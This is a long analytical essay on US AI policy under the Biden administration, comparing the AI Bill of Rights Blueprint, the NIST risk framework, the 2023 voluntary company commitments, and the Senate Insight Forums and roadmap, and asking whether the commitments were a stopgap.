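# The White House AI Commitments within the Biden Administration's Sequence of AI Policy

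## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST risk framework

The White House AI commitments are eight voluntary undertakings on AI safety, security and trust that seven companies made to President Joe Biden's administration on July 21, 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper, on October 4, 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance, on January 26, 2023. Eight more companies joined the commitments in September 2023. That autumn senators held nine closed sessions on AI, called the Insight Forums, and on October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The senators who ran the forums published a roadmap for legislation in May 2024, Apple joined the commitments that July, and President Donald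 Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. Accounts of these years often call the commitments a stopgap. Whether that is right depends largely on what each of these documents could require, and of whom.

### Five kinds of instrument

The sequence involves five kinds of instrument, which differ mainly in whom they can bind.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it can bind | How it can end |
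|---|---|---|---|
| White paper: an office's published statement of its thinking (the Blueprint) | A government office | Nobody | The office withdraws it, or a later administration ignores it |
| Voluntary standard: a recommended way of working (the risk framework) | A standards body, here a federal agency | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory | The body revises or withdraws it |
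| Company pledge: a public promise (the commitments) | A company, sometimes at a government's request | Only the company that made it, and mostly through its reputation | The company drops it, or it lapses on its own terms |
| Executive order: a president's written instruction to the government (the 2023 executive order) | The president | Federal agencies, and private companies only where existing law gives the president power over them | A later president revokes it, Congress overrides it, or a court strikes it down |
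| Statute: a law | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone within its terms, companies included | Congress repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |

Two of these rows need qualification. A pledge may have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company whose public promise misled consumers. But no official can order a company to carry out a pledge simply because it made one.

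Executive orders can look more like laws than they are. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws. The order could put federal lawyers to work immediately, but it could not cancel a state's law. House Science Committee Democrats quoted Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying that the order "can't preempt state legislative action."

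### The Blueprint

OSTP advises the president on science and technology and has no power to regulate companies. In October 2021 its director, Eric Lander, and his deputy, Alondra Nelson, opened a fact-finding exercise with an op-ed in *Wired*, "Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World." They recalled that the original Bill of Rights protected Americans from a powerful new government, and they wanted a second one "to guard against the powerful technologies we have created."

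At that stage, Lander told a Stanford conference that officials would use the bill of rights as the basis for regulation and legislation, according to TechTarget (2021). According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People* (2022), he and Nelson had described the list of rights as only a first step, after which agencies would have to decide how to enforce them.

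A year of listening sessions, panels and written submissions followed. The result, OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), has five principles:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and they accept that the right outcome may be not to release it.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Developers and users check whether a system treats people worse because of race, sex, disability or another trait that the law protects.
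- Data privacy. Companies collect only the data that the task strictly needs, and ask permission to use it.
- Notice and explanation. People learn that an automated system is in use and why it reached the outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People can opt out where that is appropriate, and can reach a person who is able to fix mistakes.

OSTP's principles cover any automated system, whatever its technology, that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services, such as credit, housing, jobs and health care. "Automated system" means nearly any use of computation to make or aid decisions, except passive infrastructure such as web hosting. A simple scoring formula is therefore in scope if a landlord uses it to choose tenants.

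In the technical companion to the Blueprint's principles, OSTP describes a hiring tool that learned the features of a company's employees, who were mostly men, and then marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain." An employer following the Blueprint would have compared the tool's treatment of women and men before using it. It would also have looked for proxies, meaning data that stand in for a protected trait, as "women's" does for sex. If the employer could not adequately reduce the disparity, it would have reconsidered using the tool. Independent evaluators would have had access to the system, and the employer would have published their findings where possible. Applicants would have known in advance that software was screening them, and those rejected would have received an explanation and a way to appeal to a person, either with the rejection or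 soon after.

In a legal disclaimer near the front, OSTP states that the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy," and that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A woman whom the tool rejected could not sue under the Blueprint for the employer's skipping the audit, hiding the tool or giving her no reasons. She could still sue for sex discrimination, because civil rights law forbids it whether or not the employer uses software.

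The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders in certain circumstances to notify people they turn down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has taken the position that a lender owes a specific explanation even when it does not understand its own algorithm. But no similar general federal duty covered employers that screened résumés with their own software. OSTP acknowledged such gaps, writing that some of the protections it proposed "would require new laws" or new policies and practices.

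The disclaimer meant that federal agencies did not have to follow the Blueprint either, which is more surprising because a president can give agencies orders. An earlier executive order, signed in December 2020, required certain agencies to follow nine principles when they used AI outside national security and defense. OSTP reported that agencies were bringing their systems into line with that order or retiring them. Unlike the order, the Blueprint was not binding, but individual agencies were applying existing law to the same problems. For example, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on the Blueprint's release lists guidance on hiring algorithms and disability law that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department issued in May 2022.

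Privacy advocates read the document as a starting point. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, welcomed it in *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). In that piece, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said the White House had drawn up the blueprint and "now it must build the framework" to put the principles into practice. A week later, Winters (2022) wrote in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* that EPIC would keep pushing for laws to make these protections enforceable.

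### The risk framework

NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, does not regulate AI companies either, but its framework began with an act of Congress. A provision of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now in the U.S. Code (2021), gave NIST two years from January 1, 2021 to work with public and private organizations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems." Congress had therefore legislated on AI risk, and made the framework voluntary, before any of the Biden-era documents appeared.

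NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- It does its intended job accurately and dependably.
- It does not put people, property or the environment in danger.
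- It withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
- The people who deal with it can get information about it, and someone answers for its results.
- Users can learn how it reaches an output and what that output means.
- It protects personal privacy.
- Its makers keep harmful bias in check.

These can conflict. For instance, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST leaves the organization to resolve such tradeoffs in context.

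The working part of the framework consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose the employer with the hiring tool adopts them. Under "govern," it writes policies and a procedure for retiring the tool safely, decides who is accountable for the tool's risks, and has senior executives take responsibility for decisions about it. Under "map," it records what the tool is for, which laws apply and whom it could harm. At this stage, someone should notice that the tool was trained on data from a mostly male workforce. The employer also documents its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept to achieve its objectives.

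Under "measure," the employer tests the tool for bias, brings in assessors who did not build it and documents any risks it cannot measure. Under "manage," the employer decides whether to go ahead with the tool. NIST's possible responses to a high-priority risk include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. If the employer adopts the tool, it monitors the tool's performance, gives people a way to appeal and keeps the means to switch it off.

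The framework is weak as a constraint on the employer because NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. If testing shows that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the employer decides how large a gap is acceptable, subject to discrimination law. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop where risks are unacceptable, and it includes catastrophic risks among its examples, but it cannot force anyone to stop.

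Organizations can also choose which parts of the framework to apply. NIST acknowledged that using the framework will not by itself produce accountability or "provide the appropriate incentives." It did not yet have evidence that the framework made systems more trustworthy, and it left that evaluation to future work.

Both documents proved easy to set aside or change. The Blueprint's pages, including *From Principles to Practice*, remain on an archive of the Biden White House site, labeled "historical material." The risk framework is still in use, but NIST's online edition of *AI RMF 1.0* carries a notice that it is being revised. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

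### Whether the two documents conflict

The Blueprint starts from the person affected by a decision, while the risk framework starts from the organization that builds or uses the system. For the rejected applicant, this difference matters most when the employer has done its analysis and wants to proceed anyway. Under the Blueprint, she should still get notice, an explanation and, where appropriate, a human reviewer. Under the risk framework, the employer weighs her interests along with the other factors it has identified. The practical advice still overlaps heavily, since both documents recommend testing before release, outside evaluation, monitoring and some way to appeal.

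Two House Republicans, Science Committee chair Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Oversight Committee chair James Comer of Kentucky, thought the differences were serious. In a letter dated January 19, 2023, a week before NIST released its final text, they told OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's work "in numerous instances." Their examples were the definition of AI and the principles for trustworthy systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*. According to Edwards (2023), *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP*, they attached 17 questions, including whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST and whether it meant to promote the Blueprint as a model for federal, state and local governments.

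They also objected that OSTP's year of consultation had been less rigorous and less open than the process at NIST, which had published several drafts for comment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* made a similar complaint on behalf of business.

Nelson responded publicly at NIST's launch event on January 26. In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Nelson (2023) called the two documents "complementary frameworks" and said that each body had contributed to the other's work. Prabhakar replied to the congressmen in a letter, which FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* revealed in August 2023. "These documents are not contradictory," she wrote, arguing mainly that the Blueprint does not define AI because it covers the broader class of automated systems.

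Prabhakar seems to have been right about the wording, since the two documents differed in scope without contradicting each other, and the employer in the example could follow both at once. The congressmen's worry about confusion was better founded, because a company reading both would find two vocabularies and two lists of principles. Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon Web Services, told FedScoop in *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* that the inconsistencies were real. She doubted that they had "massive implications" while both documents were non-binding, but said that definitions matter once they create binding requirements or liability. That probably explains much of the dispute's intensity, since either document could have become the template for a later law, and Lucas's committee wanted it to be the one that Congress had ordered.

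### What both left open in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, eight weeks after the Blueprint and eight weeks before the risk framework. Neither document was written with the most capable general-purpose models in mind. Much of the advice in both assumes that someone can state what a system is for and then test it for that purpose. This works for a hiring tool but less well for a model that can write software, answer medical questions and draft legal letters, because its developer cannot list all the uses in advance. NIST's main text mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, only as a possible subject for a "profile," its term for an adaptation of the framework to a particular setting or activity. NIST released a companion framework for generative AI in 2024, as News From The States reported.

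The two documents also had no company signatories, so a developer could endorse the risk framework and ignore much of it without breaking a promise. Seven companies had signed up to the new voluntary commitments by the time OSTP spokesperson Subhan Cheema told FedScoop, in the summer of 2023, that the commitments "build on" both documents.

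## The 2023 commitments and what made them a stopgap

### How the companies came to sign

Quartz recalled in July 2023 that ChatGPT's release had prompted awe and worry about jobs and disinformation. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped by to tell them that companies must ensure their products are safe before releasing them. According to the White House (2023) readout, officials asked the companies to act consistently with the Blueprint and the risk framework. The meeting covered transparency, ways of evaluating AI systems and protection from attackers, all of which reappeared in the commitments.

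Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that officials had called the May meeting to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. They then worked on the commitments with the companies, he said, and the companies "came back in July" with the result. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the policy effort, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*.

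On July 21, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Biden for the announcement. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told the Associated Press (2023) that the field was "supercompetitive and we wouldn't come together under other circumstances." On September 12, eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

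### The eight commitments

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, puts the first two commitments under safety, the next two under security and the last four under trust. Each company undertakes to:

1. Carry out internal and external red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail. The company gives significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
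2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, by setting up or joining a forum that develops common safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, so the company limits access to staff who need it and watches for insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, for example through bounties.
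5. Develop ways for people to recognize AI-generated audio and images, such as watermarks or records of where a file came from.
6. Publish reports on significant new models, covering safety tests, limitations, appropriate uses and effects on fairness.
7. Prioritize research on the risks that AI poses to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

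Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company has published a report or opened a bounty program, but can hardly judge whether it has "prioritized" research enough. The second commitment quickly produced a visible result. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on safety, five days after the announcement. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders.

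The fifth commitment does not cover text. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called this a missed opportunity in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. He added that people can generally defeat a watermark by editing or paraphrasing the output.

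### Which models were in scope

The commitments on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports apply only to models "within scope." In July, that meant generative models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, for which the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lowered the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one.

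Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some overall measure of power, and a smaller company's best scores 70. The company releases a model that scores 85. The July wording doesn't commit the company to red-team the model or publish a report on it, because the model is less powerful than the industry's best, but the September wording does. If the company then releases a cheaper model that scores 80, neither wording covers it, even if far more people use it.

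The change made sense for the September group. A company well behind OpenAI could have signed the July text and gone years without releasing a model that triggered its main duties. But the White House did not specify how to measure overall power in either version. It also left unclear whether "current" meant the day of signing or the day of each release. If the July benchmark stayed at GPT-4, the main duties would cover more and more new models as the technology improved. If it moved with the industry, they would cover only a model more powerful than every rival.

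Both wordings left out models that were already on the market. Meta had released its language model Llama 2, including the weights, days before the July announcement, and within a day someone had posted a version without the safeguards, according to Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president. They also left out narrow systems such as the résumé-screening tool that downgraded women. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, thought regulating such systems mattered too, but that getting voluntary commitments from everyone able to build one would be "near impossible." By contrast, the seven companies in the July announcement included most of those able to build a frontier model.

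### Whether the commitments were temporary by design

The word "stopgap" appeared in press coverage almost at once. Reporting the September round for Reuters, Bartz (2023), in *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI*, wrote that people saw the step as a stopgap because Congress had discussed AI legislation but passed nothing significant. The description makes three claims:

- The commitments were temporary by design.
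- They were needed because no law was available.
- They held the place until binding rules arrived.

The second and third depend on what Congress and the president could do and later did. The 2023 documents are enough to test the first.

The best evidence that the commitments were a stopgap is their expiry clause, which is the same in July and September. Companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." In its preface to the July text, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." Biden said the same day, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that managing the risk would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight."

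The September text has no such preface. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House instead described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action" and mentioned a coming executive order and bipartisan legislation. This was a looser goal than binding obligations, since an order that only instructed federal agencies would also count as government action.

The preface and the fact sheet were the administration's own statements. The companies' intentions appear in the expiry clause, and it leaves a good deal undefined:

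- Whose regulations count. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, China had just issued rules on generative AI, and American states could pass laws of their own. The law firm Morrison Foerster assumed that the clause referred to federal rules in Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, but the word "federal" is not in it.
- Which issues must overlap. If Congress required watermarks on images and did nothing else, the fifth commitment might lapse, or all eight might, or none.
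- Who decides. The clause gives no official or outside body the job of declaring that the condition has been met, so in practice each company would judge for itself.

The commitments also have no end date or scheduled review. If regulations never came, the commitments would continue indefinitely on paper, though a company that withdrew would be abandoning an intention more than breaking a term.

Some officials seem to have expected further pledges as well as laws. White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said "we've got to figure out the next round of commitments as the technologies change," according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). He and other officials said they would struggle to keep pace without stricter rules from Congress and money for regulators.

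The companies had mixed motives. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprinted New York Times report, described the standards as partly an effort to "forestall, or shape" legislation through self-policing. Yet Microsoft said the same day that it would support licensing for highly capable models, a much heavier burden than any of the commitments it had just signed.

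The first claim is right about what the administration wanted and what the companies said they intended. It describes the commitments' design less well, because they would end only if someone else acted, and nobody had a deadline for acting.

### Testing before release in the three documents

The commitments also had to fit with the administration's two existing documents. The second commitment cites NIST's risk framework as an example of the shared standards that a forum could "develop, advance, and adopt," but the companies do not promise to follow it. The commitments do not mention the Blueprint, although Biden listed it among his administration's earlier steps when he announced them. The Blueprint's concerns about bias and privacy appear, mainly in the seventh commitment, but as subjects for research. The commitments do not offer people an explanation or a way to reach a human reviewer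 when an automated system turns them down.

All three documents recommend testing, and comparing their recommendations shows how the administration's approach had changed. The Blueprint's recommendation is in the White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, and the risk framework's is in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

| | Blueprint | Risk framework | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems to test | Automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services | Any AI system that an organization chooses to apply it to | New generative models above the scope limit |
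| Testers | The developer, plus independent evaluators with real access | The organization, including staff who did not build the system, outside assessors or both | The company, drawing on independent experts |
| After a bad result | Consider not releasing; keep an unsafe system out of use until the risk is reduced | Decide whether to proceed, given the organization's own risk tolerance | No stated effect on release |
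| Results | Publish whenever possible | Document | Publish, except for details too dangerous to disclose |
| Who promised to do it | Nobody | Nobody | Seven companies by July 2023, fifteen by September |

Suppose a hospital wants to use a new general-purpose model, more powerful than GPT-4, to advise patients, and tests show that it sometimes recommends dangerous doses. Under the Blueprint, the developer and hospital would compare it with the clinicians who now give this advice, and keep it out of use until they had dealt with the problem. Under the risk framework, they would decide whether the remaining danger was within the limit they had set. Under the commitments, the developer would disclose the weakness in its public report and could then release the model.

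Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that the companies had not said whether senior managers must see red-team results before approving a release, or whether outside experts would test the final version of a model or only an earlier one. Bloomberg Government wrote that the companies had to report risks such as bias but did not have to eliminate them.

The timing of the tests is less firm than the publicity suggested. In the July fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said the companies would test their systems "before their release." The first commitment refers to red-teaming "for all major public releases" but does not specify when. The sixth requires results from tests of a model's "fitness for deployment," so testing before release is the natural reading, but the explicit promise is in the fact sheet.

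The commitments improved on the earlier documents because they listed dangers specific to powerful general-purpose models, such as help with building weapons, and because companies signed them. But they covered far fewer systems and omitted the Blueprint's advice to hold back unsafe ones.

### Objections at the launch

The most common complaint was that nobody would check whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, asked which outsiders would do the testing, whether the government would certify those testers, and what criteria they would use to call a product safe. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, doubted that the companies would keep their word. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien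 and Miller, 2023) quotes his statement that "many tech companies do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, but he also said that "we do need legislation." Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), which includes the interview, noted that the White House had no exact plan for holding a company to account.

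The Federal Trade Commission had already treated some broken public promises as violations of Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, so a company that ignored its commitments could face a case, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Kelley Drye, another law firm, made the same argument in its headline, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, added in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that testing and reporting would produce documents that the commission could use as evidence.

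This answer works for only some of the commitments. If a company announced that outside experts had red-teamed a model when none had, the commission could pursue a specific false statement. It would have much less basis for acting if a company had merely failed to "work toward" sharing information. Consistent with this, Holland & Knight (2026) reported in August 2026 that the commission was still pursuing concrete misrepresentations about what AI products can do, a narrower task than policing pledges about safety research.

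Critics also said the companies had promised what they were already doing. The New York Times called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator" and noted that companies had commercial reasons to guard their model weights anyway. Seamans agreed that all seven companies surely tested their products already, but thought using outside testers was new. Suleyman, a signatory, said letting red-teamers try to break a model and then sharing their methods with competitors was "a pretty significant commitment."

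Nonnecke replied that existing practices were not guaranteed to last. In recent layoffs, technology companies had cut trust and safety staff first, and they had made it harder for outside researchers to access their systems. She also saw a legal advantage in voluntary disclosure. A court had struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political ads because it compelled speech, and a law forcing AI companies to open up their data and models might also be struck down. If she was right, a pledge could in some respects achieve more than the statute meant to replace it, at least while the companies kept the pledge.

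Critics also objected to what the commitments left out. The Associated Press listed jobs, competition, the environmental impact of building models, and the use of copyrighted work to train them. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blamed the "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors." She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly never volunteer to address, because doing so could hurt their business models. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, worried that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say.

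Kak's criticism largely holds even though the administration was also meeting civil rights and labor leaders, had invited other companies to join and had, through Zients, called the commitments "just a start." A pledge that needs every signatory's consent will tend to leave out whatever one of them strongly opposes. Limits on releasing model weights are a likely example, since Meta published some of its most advanced models and most of the other signatories did not. Scharre called the lack of any real limit on intentional releases "a gaping hole."

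Scharre still called the commitments "a valuable first step," provided they led to binding regulation. The White House agreed, at least officially. Observers disagreed about whether the pledges would make such regulation more likely. Morrison Foerster thought they might guide future rules or "perhaps forestall" them, because Congress might feel less urgency if companies behaved well voluntarily. The New York Times predicted that promises this weak were unlikely to slow legislation.

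## The Senate forums and the legislation that did not pass

### What Congress had done by July 2023

The Senate's main effort to legislate on AI had barely begun when the first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had announced his plan for AI legislation one month earlier, on June 21, and the first Insight Forum met on September 13, the day after the next eight companies signed. In July, a few senators were working on narrower problems, such as AI-generated disinformation in elections. The main effort stalled later, mostly in 2024. These dates do not support the second claim in the stopgap description, that the White House needed the commitments because no law was available, insofar as it suggests that Congress had already tried to legislate and failed.

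Schumer set out his plan in a speech that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. His aims were security, accountability, protection of democratic foundations, and AI systems whose answers users can understand, with innovation as the "north star." He planned to invite experts to the Senate that fall because he thought hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, would be too slow for the technology. Committees would still write the bills, and he warned that success was not guaranteed. He also argued that companies might not adopt safeguards if their competitors didn't have to, a problem that pledges can solve only if every competitor signs.

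On the day of the July announcement, Schumer commended Biden and called for legislation "to build and expand on" the president's actions (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*). Three days later Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Biden that making laws was Congress's responsibility and suggested ways to strengthen the commitments "in the interim" (Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation*, 2023). He wanted companies to extend them to less capable models and to promise consumers protection from abuses such as nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images.

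Two analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, saw the pledges as more than a substitute for a law, arguing in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) that companies and governments can create and refine such "soft law" much faster than legislation. The R Street Institute, which favors limited government, disputed that there was a legal gap, rejecting Schumer's warning of a "total free for all" without new guardrails. Its paper *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* argues that state consumer protection laws already governed algorithmic systems, and that courts could apply product liability, negligence and contract law to new AI problems.

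R Street was right that AI companies were already subject to law, but much of that law applies after someone has been harmed. A patient injured by a model's bad advice might sue its developer, and the prospect of a lawsuit might persuade a careful developer to test its models. But no federal statute required developers to red-team a powerful general-purpose model before release or to publish the results, and Congress could hardly have written one in the eleven weeks between the May White House meeting and the July announcement.

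### The nine Insight Forums

Schumer ran the forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. More than 150 experts took part, and the group later published a summary of each session.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Main points in the senators' summary |
|---|---|---|
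| September 13 | Opening session | Everyone agreed that government had a role in both innovation and guardrails |
| October 24 | Innovation | Everyone supported federal research spending that would reach $32 billion a year |
| November 1 | The workforce | Nobody could be sure how fast AI would change jobs; many urged employers to start training staff |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as housing and health care | Some wanted developers to test systems for effects on civil rights and safety before use |
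| November 8 | Elections and democracy | Proposals included watermarks and voter education |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | Opaque systems and unclear law might make it hard to assign blame for harm |
| November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | Creators described unauthorized digital replicas of themselves |
| December 6 | Long-term risks | Participants differed widely on the danger of catastrophe; most wanted more research |
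| December 6 | National security | The country had to stay ahead of its adversaries and invest more |

The public could not attend the opening session. Schumer wanted an "unvarnished" conversation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation*, and the working group later explained that it had wanted experts to challenge one another candidly. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators had to listen without asking questions, as Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reports.

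Warren's criticism of the format was reasonable. Schumer had rejected ordinary hearings partly because of their five-minute rounds of questions, but at the first forum each participant had three minutes to speak and senators could not question the executives directly, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). The forums were only partly secret, since the working group published the names of all participants and links to written statements from the later sessions.

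Eight of the fifteen companies that had signed the commitments sent people to the first forum, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, which had signed the day before. Schumer used the commitments to argue for a law. He told reporters afterwards that many companies in the room had joined the White House's voluntary guidelines, but that "rogue companies" would refuse and drag the others down. He said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that only government could put guardrails in place.

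More than 60 senators came to the first session, but attendance then fell. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists only two senators besides the hosts at the session on long-term risks and five at the one on national security. Thirteen of the 127 people who attended the first seven forums came from labor unions. Of the 21 participants in the national security session, two represented civil society groups and one represented a union.

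At the session on long-term risks, Schumer asked the 17 participants to estimate the probabilities of doom and of a hopeful outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that several people had put the probability of doom at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. Russell thought senators should not have invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to a discussion of it. The session ended without agreement on how serious the danger was, and Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

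### The Senate roadmap

The working group published its 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024. The senators called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense, a figure they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law that would regulate data brokers and limit how much data companies collect. The roadmap did not include a bill. On most other subjects, the senators encouraged committees to "consider" or "explore" legislation.

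The working group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards." This went further than the commitments, which do not cover what a company should do with a model that performs badly. But it was only encouragement, and the industry would set the standards. The group asked committees to decide which circumstances "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation," so after nine forums the four senators had not settled when, if ever, testing before release should be required.

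The senators also wanted committees to support better methods for red-teaming, bug bounties, and physical and cyber security standards, and to consider a center where companies and the government could share information about AI risks. These ideas closely resemble the first four commitments. They never mentioned the commitments, although Schumer had promised ten months earlier to build on them.

Industry liked the roadmap. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, welcomed its focus on innovation, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to help carry it out. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions from civil society, almost all of them negative. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George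 Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias," two of them in the appendix. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint, wrote that a year behind closed doors had produced a document without corporate accountability or protection of basic rights. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation.

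Schumer defended the roadmap by saying that committees, not working groups, write laws. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said he hoped Congress would pass some AI legislation by the end of 2024 and that the Senate would not hold back bills that were ready while it worked on others. That gave the committees seven and a half months, a period that included a presidential election.

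### Where the bills stopped

Four proposals from 2023 and 2024 show how far Congress got on testing, licensing and the wider question of accountability:

- By September 2023 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a government body that would audit certain AI systems for harms before granting them a license. Congress did not enact it.
- The TEST AI Act, a Senate bill of October 2023, reached the calendar of the full Senate on December 17, 2024, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*. It got no further.
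- John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. The Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, 2024, as AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* records, but did not formally report it to the Senate until December 18.
- The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bill of April 2024 that included federal "grand challenge" research programs, also reached the calendar on December 18, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*.

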